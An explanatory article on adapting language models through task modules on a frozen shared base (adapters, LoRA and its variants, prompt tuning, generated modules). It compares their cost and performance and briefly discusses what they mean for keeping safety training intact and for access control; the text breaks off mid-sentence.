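# Adapting language models with task-specific weights on a shared base

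## What does it mean to separate task weights from shared weights?

Developers adapt a language model to a new task by training it further on examples of that task. They can update every weight in the model, or keep the existing weights fixed and train a small extra set for that task alone. The second approach divides the model into a *shared base*, the weights that all tasks and users have in common, and *task modules*, each a separate set of weights for one task, domain, customer or capability. Each request runs through the base together with whichever module applies.

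Engineers first wanted to separate task weights from shared weights because it saves storage. Safety researchers have since taken an interest because a developer could withhold a capability from some users if it were kept in its own set of weights. But anyone who trains a module also changes the behaviour of a model that someone else has already tested.

### Weights, layers and stages of training

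A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and a weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A finished model is stored as a very long list of numbers, and further training produces a new list. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats the weights of fine-tuned models as a separate type from pretrained weights.

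Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, so that a pronoun's vector can include information from the noun it stands for. The *feed-forward network* then processes each token's vector separately, expanding it, applying a simple nonlinear function and compressing the result. Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

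The weights are in the matrices that do this work. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced what is now the most common kind of task module, describes four matrices in the attention part of each layer and two in the feed-forward part. If a token's vector has length *d*, each attention matrix has *d*² weights, and each feed-forward matrix has 4*d*² in the standard design. Each layer therefore has 4*d*² attention weights and 8*d*² feed-forward weights, so two-thirds of the total are in the feed-forward part. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, *d* is 12,288, so each attention matrix has about 151 million weights.

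Training sets the weights in these matrices in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. *Post-training* uses far less data and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, where outputs that score well are rewarded. Some developers add a mid-training stage in between, which *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) describes as continued pretraining on a large body of text from one domain.

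*Safety training* is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Morrison and colleagues, for example, used only supervised fine-tuning, with data chosen to train the model to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. In an ordinary model, safety training adjusts the same matrices that store grammar, chemistry and everything else learned in pretraining, so its effects are not kept in a separate set of weights.

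### The price of one copy per task

*Full fine-tuning* is further training in which every weight may change. It turns a base with weights Θ into a model with weights Θ + ΔΘ, where ΔΘ has as many entries as Θ, so each task produces a complete new model. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by cloud services, where customers bring tasks one after another and, with full fine-tuning, the provider would have to train and store a whole network for each.

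The alternative is to freeze Θ and train only a smaller set Φ. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, states the training problem this way:

$$\Phi^* \leftarrow \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\})$$

Here *D* is the task's data and *L* is the loss, which measures the model's error on that data. The loss depends on both sets of weights, but training minimises it by changing only Φ. The frozen weights are no longer updated, though the model still uses them in every computation, during training and afterwards.

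Suppose the base has *P* weights, each module has *m*, and there are *N* tasks. Full fine-tuning stores *N* × *P* weights, while a shared base with modules stores *P* + *N* × *m*. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of about that size, Thinking Machines report that a LoRA adapter has 3 million weights at the lowest setting and 0.70 billion at a high one. The totals for 100 tasks are as follows.

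| Arrangement | Added per task | Total for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned copies | 16 GB | 1,600 GB |
| Shared base, modules of 0.70 billion weights | 1.4 GB | 156 GB |
| Shared base, modules of 3 million weights | 6 MB | 16.6 GB |

The saving depends on how small *m* is relative to *P*. With the larger modules, the hundred additions together take almost nine times the space of the base. Hu and colleagues did the same calculation for GPT-3, whose weights take 350 GB. A hundred full copies would need about 35 TB, while one base with a hundred 35 MB modules would need about 354 GB.

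A provider still has to hold the whole base in memory and run it for every request, so the arithmetic above applies only to storage. Training takes less memory, though, because the usual training algorithm keeps running records for each weight it updates, and frozen weights need none. For GPT-3, this cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

These advantages matter little if small modules learn badly. Thinking Machines' intuition for why they can learn well is that post-training data carries far less information than pretraining data, so using a full-size set of new weights to store it seems wasteful.

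### From image classifiers to LoRA

The technique came to language models from image recognition. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) wanted one network to handle ten kinds of images, including aircraft, flowers, house numbers and handwritten characters. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, froze most of it, and then trained a new set of small inserted layers for each additional domain. Each inserted layer adds a learned correction to its input, so a layer whose correction is zero passes its input through unchanged.

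The version with adapters had twice as many weights as a single network, whereas ten separate networks would have had ten times as many. After the researchers tuned the training to the size of each dataset, the adapter version averaged 76.9% accuracy over the ten domains, compared with 76.5% for ten fully fine-tuned networks.

Houlsby and colleagues applied the design to text. They inserted small *adapter* layers into BERT, a Google text model, with one after the attention part of each layer and one after the feed-forward part. Each adapter reduces a token's vector to a much shorter one and then expands it again, which keeps the number of new weights low. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the adapters averaged 80.0, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Covering the nine GLUE datasets took 1.3 times BERT's weights with adapters, against 9 times with a separate fine-tuned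 model for each dataset. All of BERT's original weights were frozen except the normalisation weights, which rescale the vectors between parts. Each task had its own copy of these and its own final classifier.

Inserted layers slow down each answer because they must run in sequence with the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues avoided this delay with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a change to an existing matrix instead of inserting a layer. The change is written as the product of two thin matrices. The word "adapter" now also covers LoRA, which Thinking Machines calls the leading method for fine-tuning with few weights.

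### When to divide the model

All three methods divide a model after its main training has ended. Further training updates only the module and leaves the base frozen. Nobody has to plan for this in advance, and anyone with the weights can do it, even if they didn't help build the model.

A developer can also divide a model into parts that train separately and are combined later. Morrison and colleagues started from a finished 7-billion-weight model and gave each layer several parallel feed-forward networks, or "experts". In this mixture-of-experts design, a small router picks which experts process each token. One expert is a frozen copy of the original feed-forward network. The others specialise in mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and each trains in its own run alongside the frozen copy. Everything outside the feed-forward networks, including attention, counts as shared.

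How much of the shared part stays frozen depends on the training stage. FlexOlmo, an earlier design for joining separately trained experts, freezes all of it throughout. Morrison and colleagues found that this hurt performance badly in post-training, and they suspect that post-training has to change attention patterns as well as stored knowledge. They therefore kept the shared layers frozen in mid-training, unfroze the input and output matrices for supervised fine-tuning, and let every shared weight change in reinforcement learning. The mathematics and code runs went through all of these stages, so each ended with its own attention layers. The researchers then averaged the shared weights across all the experts' runs, froze the result, and trained only the router. The term "shared base" fits this model more loosely than it fits an adapter, because the shared weights are an average that no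 single training run produced.

The earliest moment for the division is before pretraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each feed-forward network a few small companions at the outset, one for each subject they may later want to switch off, such as virology or cybersecurity. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Labels on the training data then determine which weights an update reaches:

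- A batch of virology text runs through the core of the model and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment, on an 800-million-weight model).
- A batch of general text always updates the core. Now and then, in a fifth of cases in that experiment, it also switches on and updates a module chosen at random, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

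Every part of a GRAM model is trained, but a module is not updated on batches that do not involve it. Roland and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. First, an adapter added after pretraining may lack the capacity to absorb a subject at the scale of pretraining. Second, the cleanest alternative is to train a separate model for each set of permitted subjects, with the other subjects filtered out of its data, which repeats the most expensive stage for every set. Their setting had five such sets and would have needed five pretraining runs instead of one. The drawback of GRAM is that someone has to name the sensitive subjects before training begins, because knowledge of any subject without its own module ends up in the core with everything else.

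### Kept apart or folded in

A LoRA module amounts to a change in an existing weight matrix, so a developer can add that change to the base weights and store the sum instead of keeping the module separate. This is called *folding in*. The folded model is the same size as the base and runs at the same speed. Hu and colleagues present this as one of LoRA's main attractions, and a service with a single task has little reason not to fold.

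Folding a module into the base weights removes the advantages of keeping it separate. A server can swap a separate module for another customer's between requests, switch it off, or run the same prompt with and without it to see what it contributes. An auditor can examine its weights alone. None of this is possible with only a folded model, because its matrices have the same shape as before and no entry is marked as old or new. Someone who still has the module can reverse the step by subtracting it, and someone who has the original base can find the changes by comparing the two models, but someone who receives only the folded file can do neither. So when a company says it "uses adapters", outsiders learn little about what they can check unless the company also says whether it deploys and releases them separately or folded into the base.

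### Two safety questions

The first worry is whether the base's safety training still holds while a module is running. Freezing leaves the weights that carry the safety training unchanged, so removing the module restores the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that the training holds while the module is in use. Rebuffi and colleagues measured the benefit of keeping the original model recoverable. Full fine-tuning on aircraft pictures cut their network's accuracy on ImageNet from about 60% to 1.1%, while the network with adapters stayed at 59.2% because it did not use the aircraft adapter for ImageNet pictures.

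With the module switched on, the model can get worse at things the base did well. *Neutral Residues* (Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou, 2025) describes an experiment in which a mainly English model learned French through adapters on a frozen base, and the adapters stayed active for English text. Prediction error fell from 1.175 to 0.810 on French but rose from 0.663 to 0.720 on English. Mixing 10% English into the training data brought the English figure down to 0.687, while French barely worsened. The base weights were the same in all these cases. The experiment did not test safety, but refusing harmful requests is also a behaviour of the base, and freezing the weights protects it no more than it protected English. The risk is greater when someone wants to remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is easier in models with openly released weights, and that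 nobody can recall such a model after release.

The other question is whether removing weights can remove a capability. Refusal training and output filters leave the knowledge in the model and try to block its use, so a user who gets past the block can use all of it. Deleting a virology module would be a stronger measure, but only if the module contains the model's knowledge of virology. With GRAM this has to be tested, because virology text sometimes updates the core too. A poor score after deletion is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone, since a little further training may bring it back. Roland and colleagues therefore fine-tune the reduced model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject and then measure it again.

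## How do the small-module methods work?

These methods differ in where the trained parameters enter the computation. This placement determines whether a developer can later merge the module into the base model and whether the module slows down each request.

Several of these methods act inside attention, which uses four matrices. Three of them compute a *query*, a *key* and a *value* from each token's vector. To update a token, the model multiplies that token's query with the key of every position the token can draw on, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values. The fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back into the token's vector.

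### Inserted layers

The bottleneck adapter of Houlsby and colleagues takes the output *h* of the attention part or the feed-forward part and adds a correction to it:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{up}\, f(W_{down}\, h)$$

The matrix *W*<sub>down</sub> shortens *h* from length *d* to length *m*, *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and *W*<sub>up</sub> restores the original length. One adapter has 2*md* + *d* + *m* weights, including the constants added at each step. In BERT-large, where *d* is 1,024, an adapter with *m* = 64 has 132,160 weights. The model has 24 layers with two adapters each, so the adapters add about 6.3 million weights, or 2% of the model's 330 million. Houlsby and colleagues used adapters that added from about 0.5% to 8%. They started both matrices near zero so that each adapter at first passed *h* through almost unchanged, and found that training could fail if the starting values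 were too far from zero.

The function *f* prevents developers from merging this module into the base model's weights. Without *f*, the module's two matrices would multiply into one, which a developer could combine with the matrix before it. With *f* between them, no single matrix gives the same output for every input, so the extra layers have to stay. Hu and colleagues measured the resulting delay on GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights. A single input of 128 tokens took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design, which is 21% or 30% slower. With 32 longer inputs at once, the delay was only 2% to 3%, though the adapters in that test were also smaller. The delay is more noticeable with one short input because the processor has no other work to do while the extra steps run.

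### Trained vectors in the prompt

A written prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. But the model converts the prompt's words into vectors using a fixed table, so the prompt writer can only choose among vectors that stand for real tokens. *Prompt tuning* instead trains the vectors directly. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few trained vectors in front of the input and froze everything else. For the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion weights, five vectors of 4,096 numbers each add up to 20,480 trained numbers per task.

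The method matched full fine-tuning on that model but fell behind on smaller ones. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) likewise says the method catches up at around ten billion weights. T5 had been pretrained to fill marked gaps in text, so Lester and colleagues first trained it for another 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text. They did this once and reused the resulting base for every task.

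*Prefix tuning* gives the trained vectors more influence by placing them at every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, added positions whose keys and values come from a trained matrix instead of from the layer below. To make GPT-2 turn data tables into sentences, they trained about 250,000 parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model. Training the matrix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix with a feed-forward network, which they discarded after training.

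There is a limit to what extra positions can do within one layer. Suppose a token gives a share λ of its attention to the prefix. Its new attention output is then

$$(1-\lambda)\, o_{original} + \lambda\, o_{prefix}$$

where *o*<sub>original</sub> is what it would have been without the prefix. The weights on all the original tokens shrink by the same factor, 1 − λ, so their proportions stay the same. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, make this point about models that answer questions on images: an added position cannot, within a layer, shift attention from the question to the image. It can do so indirectly, since later layers receive different inputs.

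Ding and colleagues instead add two trained vectors to the tokens already in the prompt, which changes those tokens' queries and keys without lengthening the prompt. They add one vector to the final token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other to the rest of the prompt. On a 7-billion-weight model for images and text, training these vectors, which total 8,192 numbers, gave a score of 76.1% on a standard question-answering test, compared with 74.7% for a LoRA with 19.7 million. Ding and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples and reported the score from the best pass through the data, so the result is weak evidence about larger datasets.

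Prompt and prefix tuning take up room that the user's text could use, and a longer prefix does not always help. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues saw performance drop with more than 256 trained positions at the input, or more than 32 when the positions were trained at every layer. They suspect that adding too many trained positions makes the input less like the pretraining data.

### Biases and scaling factors

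In many models, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a *bias*, a vector of constants, to compute *Wx* + *b*. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained only the biases and each task's final classifier. The biases make up 0.08% of BERT-large's parameters. The new biases replace the old ones, so the model runs as fast as before.

The key biases did not change during training, because adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The biases of the queries and the first feed-forward matrix changed most. Training only these two kinds, which make up half of all the biases, lowered the smaller BERT-base's average GLUE score from 82.4 to 81.1. BitFit needs a base model that has biases, and Meta's Llama models leave them out of these matrices.

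(IA)³, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, rescales numbers inside each layer instead of adding to them as BitFit does. Each layer gets three trained vectors, which multiply the keys, the values and the intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward network, entry by entry. All the factors start at one, so the untrained module has no effect. The vectors have 6*d* entries per layer, against the 12*d*² weights of a standard layer, or about 0.01% when *d* is 4,096. A developer can fold the vectors into the base weights, because multiplying one entry of a matrix's output by 1.3 has the same effect as multiplying the row that produces it by 1.3. The method can strengthen or weaken the features a layer already computes, but it can't mix them into new ones at that point.

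### LoRA step by step

LoRA changes the weight matrices themselves. Take a frozen matrix *W* that turns a vector of length *d*<sub>in</sub> into one of length *d*<sub>out</sub>. The adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

*A* has *r* rows and *d*<sub>in</sub> columns, and *B* has *d*<sub>out</sub> rows and *r* columns, so the product *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The developer chooses the *rank* *r*, which is a whole number. The constant α sets the strength of the change. Training updates only *A* and *B*.

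A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, *A* and *B* have 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is 256 times fewer. For a square matrix of width *d* and rank *r* adaptation, this factor is *d*/(2*r*), so doubling the rank halves it. At rank 2,048, *A* and *B* together have as many weights as the full matrix.

A three-by-three example at rank 1 shows the computation. Let α = 2 and

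$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\\-0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

1. The frozen matrix gives *Wx* = (3, 2, 3).
2. *A* reduces the input to a single number, *Ax* = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.
3. *B* expands that number to *BAx* = (0.2, 0, −0.4), and the factor α/*r* = 2 makes it (0.4, 0, −0.8).
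4. The sum is the adapted output, (3.4, 2, 2.2).

The input reaches the module only through *Ax*. For the input (1, 5, −1), *Ax* is zero, so the output is the same as the base model's. A rank-8 module responds to eight directions in the input and can change the output in eight directions.

Hu and colleagues fill *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros. The product *BA* is then zero, so *W*′ equals *W* and training starts from exactly the base model. If *A* were also zero, the module would never learn. Training changes each weight according to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The slope for *B* has *Ax* as a factor and the slope for *A* has *B* as a factor, so both slopes would be zero at every step. With a random *A*, the first step changes *B*, and after that both matrices can change.

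The factor α/*r* scales the product *BA*, which is a sum of *r* rank-1 pieces, one for each row of *A* and the matching column of *B*. Thinking Machines point out that dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average, so the expected size of the first update is the same at any rank. A developer can then try several ranks without searching for a new step size each time. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and left it there, Thinking Machines use 32, and *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses twice the rank, which makes the factor a constant 2.

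Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and in most experiments only the query and value matrices. They compared two setups on GPT-3, each with 18 million trained weights, on a task of writing database queries. Adapting both the query and value matrices at rank 4 scored 73.7%, while adapting the query matrix alone at rank 8 scored 70.4%. Spreading the weights over more matrices worked better than using a higher rank in one. Thinking Machines recommend adapting every matrix, especially those in the feed-forward network, because attention-only modules learned less even with as many weights. Llama models have four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices per layer, so this means seven adapters per layer. At rank 8, the adapters have roughly 0.3% as many weights as the 8-billion-weight model.

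**Folding in.** In the example, (α/*r*)*BA* multiplies out to a full matrix, which the developer adds to *W*:

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0&0.2\\0&0&0\\-0.4&0&-0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0&2.2\\0&1&0\\0.6&1&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *W*′ by *x* gives (3.4, 2, 2.2) again, now in one step. A server that keeps the module separate must compute *Ax* and then *B*(*Ax*) for each token. For the 4,096-wide matrix at rank 8, this increases the number of multiplications by 0.4%, but the extra steps can increase the running time by more than that.

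### Why so few weights can be enough

A model with billions of weights might seem to need billions of changes to learn a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta tested this in 2020 by restricting the changes to a small random subspace. If θ₀ is the list of all *D* base weights, they trained

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where *z* is a short list of *k* trained numbers and *P* is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all *D* weights. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest *k* that reaches a set share of the full fine-tuning score, usually 90%. For RoBERTa, a text model with a few hundred million weights, 200 trained numbers were enough on a task of recognising paraphrases.

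A control experiment in *BitFit* suggests that much of the benefit comes from having any adjustable weights at all. BERT-base averaged 62.1 on GLUE with only the classifier trained and 82.3 with full fine-tuning. Training a random 0.09% of the weights gave 78.5, about four-fifths of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training the biases did better than training the random set, at 82.4.

LoRA assumes that low-rank changes to the weight matrices are enough. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't prove this, because the random matrix *P* changes every weight a little, and the resulting change to a given matrix can have full rank even if *z* is short. Hu and colleagues took low intrinsic dimension as inspiration for their hypothesis, then tested it directly. When they adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices for the database task, the model scored 73.4% with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64. They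 also compared separately trained modules of rank 8 and rank 64 and found that only the strongest directions overlapped, which suggests that the extra ranks had mostly stored noise.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also compares a learned change with the query matrix it modified. The original matrix had a magnitude of 0.32 along the four main directions of a rank-4 change, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The change had a magnitude of 6.91, so the module strengthened, by a factor of about twenty, directions that were already present but weak in the base. At rank 64 the factor was only about two, presumably because the added directions mattered less.

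This fits the view, which Ben-Zaken and colleagues also favour, that fine-tuning mostly exposes abilities learned in pretraining and teaches little that is new. If so, small modules should fail when a task needs abilities the base lacks. For example, Hu and colleagues expect retraining the whole model to work better than a low-rank change when the task is in a language the base never learned.

### QLoRA and DoRA

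*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) separates LoRA variants that improve results from those that use fewer computing resources. DoRA is a widely used example of the first group, and QLoRA of the second.

QLoRA (Dettmers et al., 2023) reduces the memory the frozen base uses during training. It stores each base weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a step called *quantisation*. The method divides the weights into small blocks, replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 permitted values, and keeps a scale factor for each block. An 8-billion-weight model shrinks from 16 GB to about 4 GB plus the scale factors. To use a weight matrix, the software unpacks it to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the unpacked copy. The LoRA matrices stay at higher precision and train as usual.

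QLoRA trains the module on the quantised base, so the module learns to work with rounded weights that differ slightly from the originals. Folding the module into the base is harder as a result, because the developer has to unpack the base before adding *BA*. Compressing the sum back to 4 bits then rounds it again, which can erase part of a small change.

DoRA, from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. The column (3, 4), for instance, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA trains the lengths separately and leaves the direction to LoRA:

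$$W' = m \cdot \frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

The division scales each column to length one, and *m* is a trained vector with one length per column. Training could increase the length of the column (3, 4) from 5 to 6, giving (3.6, 4.8), without changing its direction. In plain LoRA, the same two matrices have to change both length and direction. *m* starts at the column lengths of *W*, so DoRA also begins exactly at the base. For the 4,096-wide matrix at rank 8, DoRA adds 4,096 weights to LoRA's 65,536. The finished *W*′ is an ordinary matrix that can replace *W*.

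### Thirteen trained weights

Even at rank 1, LoRA needs about 2.5 million trained weights on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, because *A* and *B* are as long as the matrices are wide. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this minimum with a method they call TinyLoRA. It computes the strongest input and output directions of each base matrix in advance and freezes them. In an earlier method, LoRA-XS, training sets only a small *r* by *r* matrix *R* that recombines those directions. TinyLoRA goes further and builds *R* from fixed random matrices. The change it adds to a base matrix is

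$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

*U*, Σ and *V* hold the frozen directions and their strengths, with two directions per weight matrix in the main experiments. The *P*<sub>i</sub> are random matrices, and training sets only the numbers *v*<sub>i</sub>. Several weight matrices can share the same *v*, so the whole model may need only 13 trained numbers, or even one. Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, but using them also requires the exact base model and random matrices.

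Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained weights and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 weights and 84% with 120.

The size of the improvement depends on which starting score is used. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their main results table, where the 13-weight model scores 91.8%. The gain is 15 points by the first figure and less than 4 by the second. The model had more room to improve on a set of six tests, most of them harder. Its average score there rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 weights and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Training 13 weights therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.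 The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from another group's paper, so differences in testing may account for some of the gap.

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to how little the module has to store. A worked solution trains the model on every token, including incidental wording. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt, and effects unrelated to success tend to cancel out over many attempts. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to encode a method of doing mathematics. The researchers suggest that the base model already has the knowledge and that the module changes the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer.

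Differences between models support this. Larger models needed fewer trained weights to come close to their full fine-tuning score. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge, which would leave less for the module to learn. All their experiments were in mathematics, so the result shows how few trained weights are needed to bring out a skill the base model largely has, but gives no reason to expect that 26 bytes could teach a new one.

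### Modules generated by another network

Every method described so far needs a training run for each task. A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs weights for another network, can avoid this. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used one to generate bottleneck adapters. It first trained a text model on many tasks, then trained a hypernetwork to turn a written description of a task into adapters for that model. The hypernetwork can also generate adapters from descriptions that were not in its training data.

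Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues published in 2025, generates LoRA matrices instead. A text encoder turns the task description into a vector, and the hypernetwork turns that vector into an *A* and a *B* for each adapted matrix. During training, the frozen base runs with these matrices on examples of the task, and the resulting error updates the hypernetwork. The trained hypernetwork can then produce a module for a new task in one pass, without examples. Because a short description holds little information, the hypernetwork must already have learned what kind of change suits the task described.

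Later methods give the hypernetwork more kinds of input. *vSFT* (2026) lists hypernetworks that turn documents, code repositories or skills for AI agents into LoRA modules, and proposes one that revises an agent's module in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. Developers can store and edit such a module as text and generate the weights only when they need them. *MoEGen* (2026) generates a LoRA for each input. A router selects a few compact codes to suit the prompt, and a shared hypernetwork turns them into weights.

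*PorTAL*, from Ramp Labs at the financial technology company Ramp, compares generated modules with trained ones. Each task has a trained vector of 256 numbers, which a hypernetwork turns into rank-8 LoRA matrices. Over 14 multiple-choice tasks, the base model Qwen3-4B averaged 62.7% on its own, 76.5% with separately trained LoRA modules and 75.7% with generated ones.

Ramp Labs then moved the tasks to Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family. A LoRA normally fits only the base it was trained on, because its matrices refer to directions in that model's vectors. The researchers kept the task vectors and the shared part of the hypernetwork, and retrained only a thin layer that converts the hypernetwork's output to the new model's dimensions. This raised the average on Gemma from 59.5% to 76.7%, compared with 77.8% for LoRA modules trained from scratch.

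These results are Ramp Labs' own, and the average hides weak results on some tasks. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the method recovered only about 42% of LoRA's gain. The conversion layer also needed up to 2,000 training examples per task. The task vectors came from training, not from text, so the experiment supports sharing one hypernetwork among tasks and transferring it to new models, but Ramp Labs left generating modules from a description alone to future work.

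### The methods compared

The shares below depend on the model and the chosen size. For generated modules, the hypernetwork's own weights come on top.

| Method | Where it acts | Typical share of weights | Can a developer fold it in? | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapters | After the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer | 0.5–8% | No | Extra layers in sequence: 2–3% more time in large batches, 20–30% for one short input (GPT-2 medium) |
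| Prompt tuning | Extra positions at the input | 0.0002% (T5, 11 billion weights) | No | A longer prompt |
| Prefix tuning | Extra keys and values at every layer | About 0.1% | No | Attention over extra positions |
| BitFit | Existing biases | 0.08–0.09% (BERT) | Yes, the new biases replace the old | None |
| (IA)³ | Keys, values and intermediate feed-forward numbers | About 0.01% | Yes | None if folded in, otherwise a few multiplications |
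| LoRA | Chosen weight matrices | 0.003% (GPT-3) to 9% (Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256) | Yes | None if folded in, otherwise two thin multiplications per matrix |
| QLoRA | As LoRA, on a 4-bit base | As LoRA | Yes, after unpacking the base | As LoRA, plus unpacking if the base stays at 4 bits |
| DoRA | As LoRA, plus column lengths | Slightly more than LoRA | Yes | None if folded in, otherwise slightly more than LoRA |
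| TinyLoRA | Fixed directions within weight matrices | 13 to about 1,000 weights in total | Yes | None if folded in |
| Generated LoRA | As LoRA | As LoRA | Yes | As LoRA, plus one hypernetwork pass for each new module |

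## When does a small module match full fine-tuning?

A LoRA adapter can learn a new task as well as full fine-tuning does if it has enough capacity for the information in the training data and the developer chooses the training settings well. It falls behind when trained on very large amounts of new text. Two adapted models with the same score on the new task can also differ widely in the old abilities they have lost.

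### Parity on ordinary post-training data

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For supervised training, they used Tulu3, a dataset of instructions and answers, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. They repeated each condition at a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and compared the best results so that a badly chosen rate wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. They measured prediction error instead of scores on test questions because it gives cleaner curves.

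At high ranks, the error fell along almost the same curve as in full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity. It keeps learning after that point, but learns less from each step. On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, so gaps of that size may be due to chance.

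Parity depended on several choices:

- **Which matrices have adapters.** On Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward adapters alone did about as well as adapters on every matrix, and they beat attention-only adapters of the same size (about 0.25 billion weights).
- **Batch size,** the number of examples behind each update. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind as batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to train than one full matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the penalty mainly affects developers who want large ones.
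- **Learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, and very short runs seemed to favour about 15. Thinking Machines have no adequate theory for this. A developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate would train the adapter too slowly and might wrongly blame the method.

LoRA also needs less computation per step. For a square matrix of width *N*, full fine-tuning takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to compute the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and *N*² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips the last calculation for the frozen matrix and adds 6*Nr* multiplications for its own two matrices. At a width of 4,096 and rank 8, the total is about 2.01*N*², or one-third less.

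### How much information the adapter has to hold

When Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves its mathematics. In a larger run on harder problems with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically.

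Thinking Machines had expected this from a count of bits. In the *policy gradient* method they used, the model attempts a problem, and training makes the tokens of that attempt more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average for the same problem. Only the reward brings in outside information about which answers are right. If each attempt supplies one bit, then

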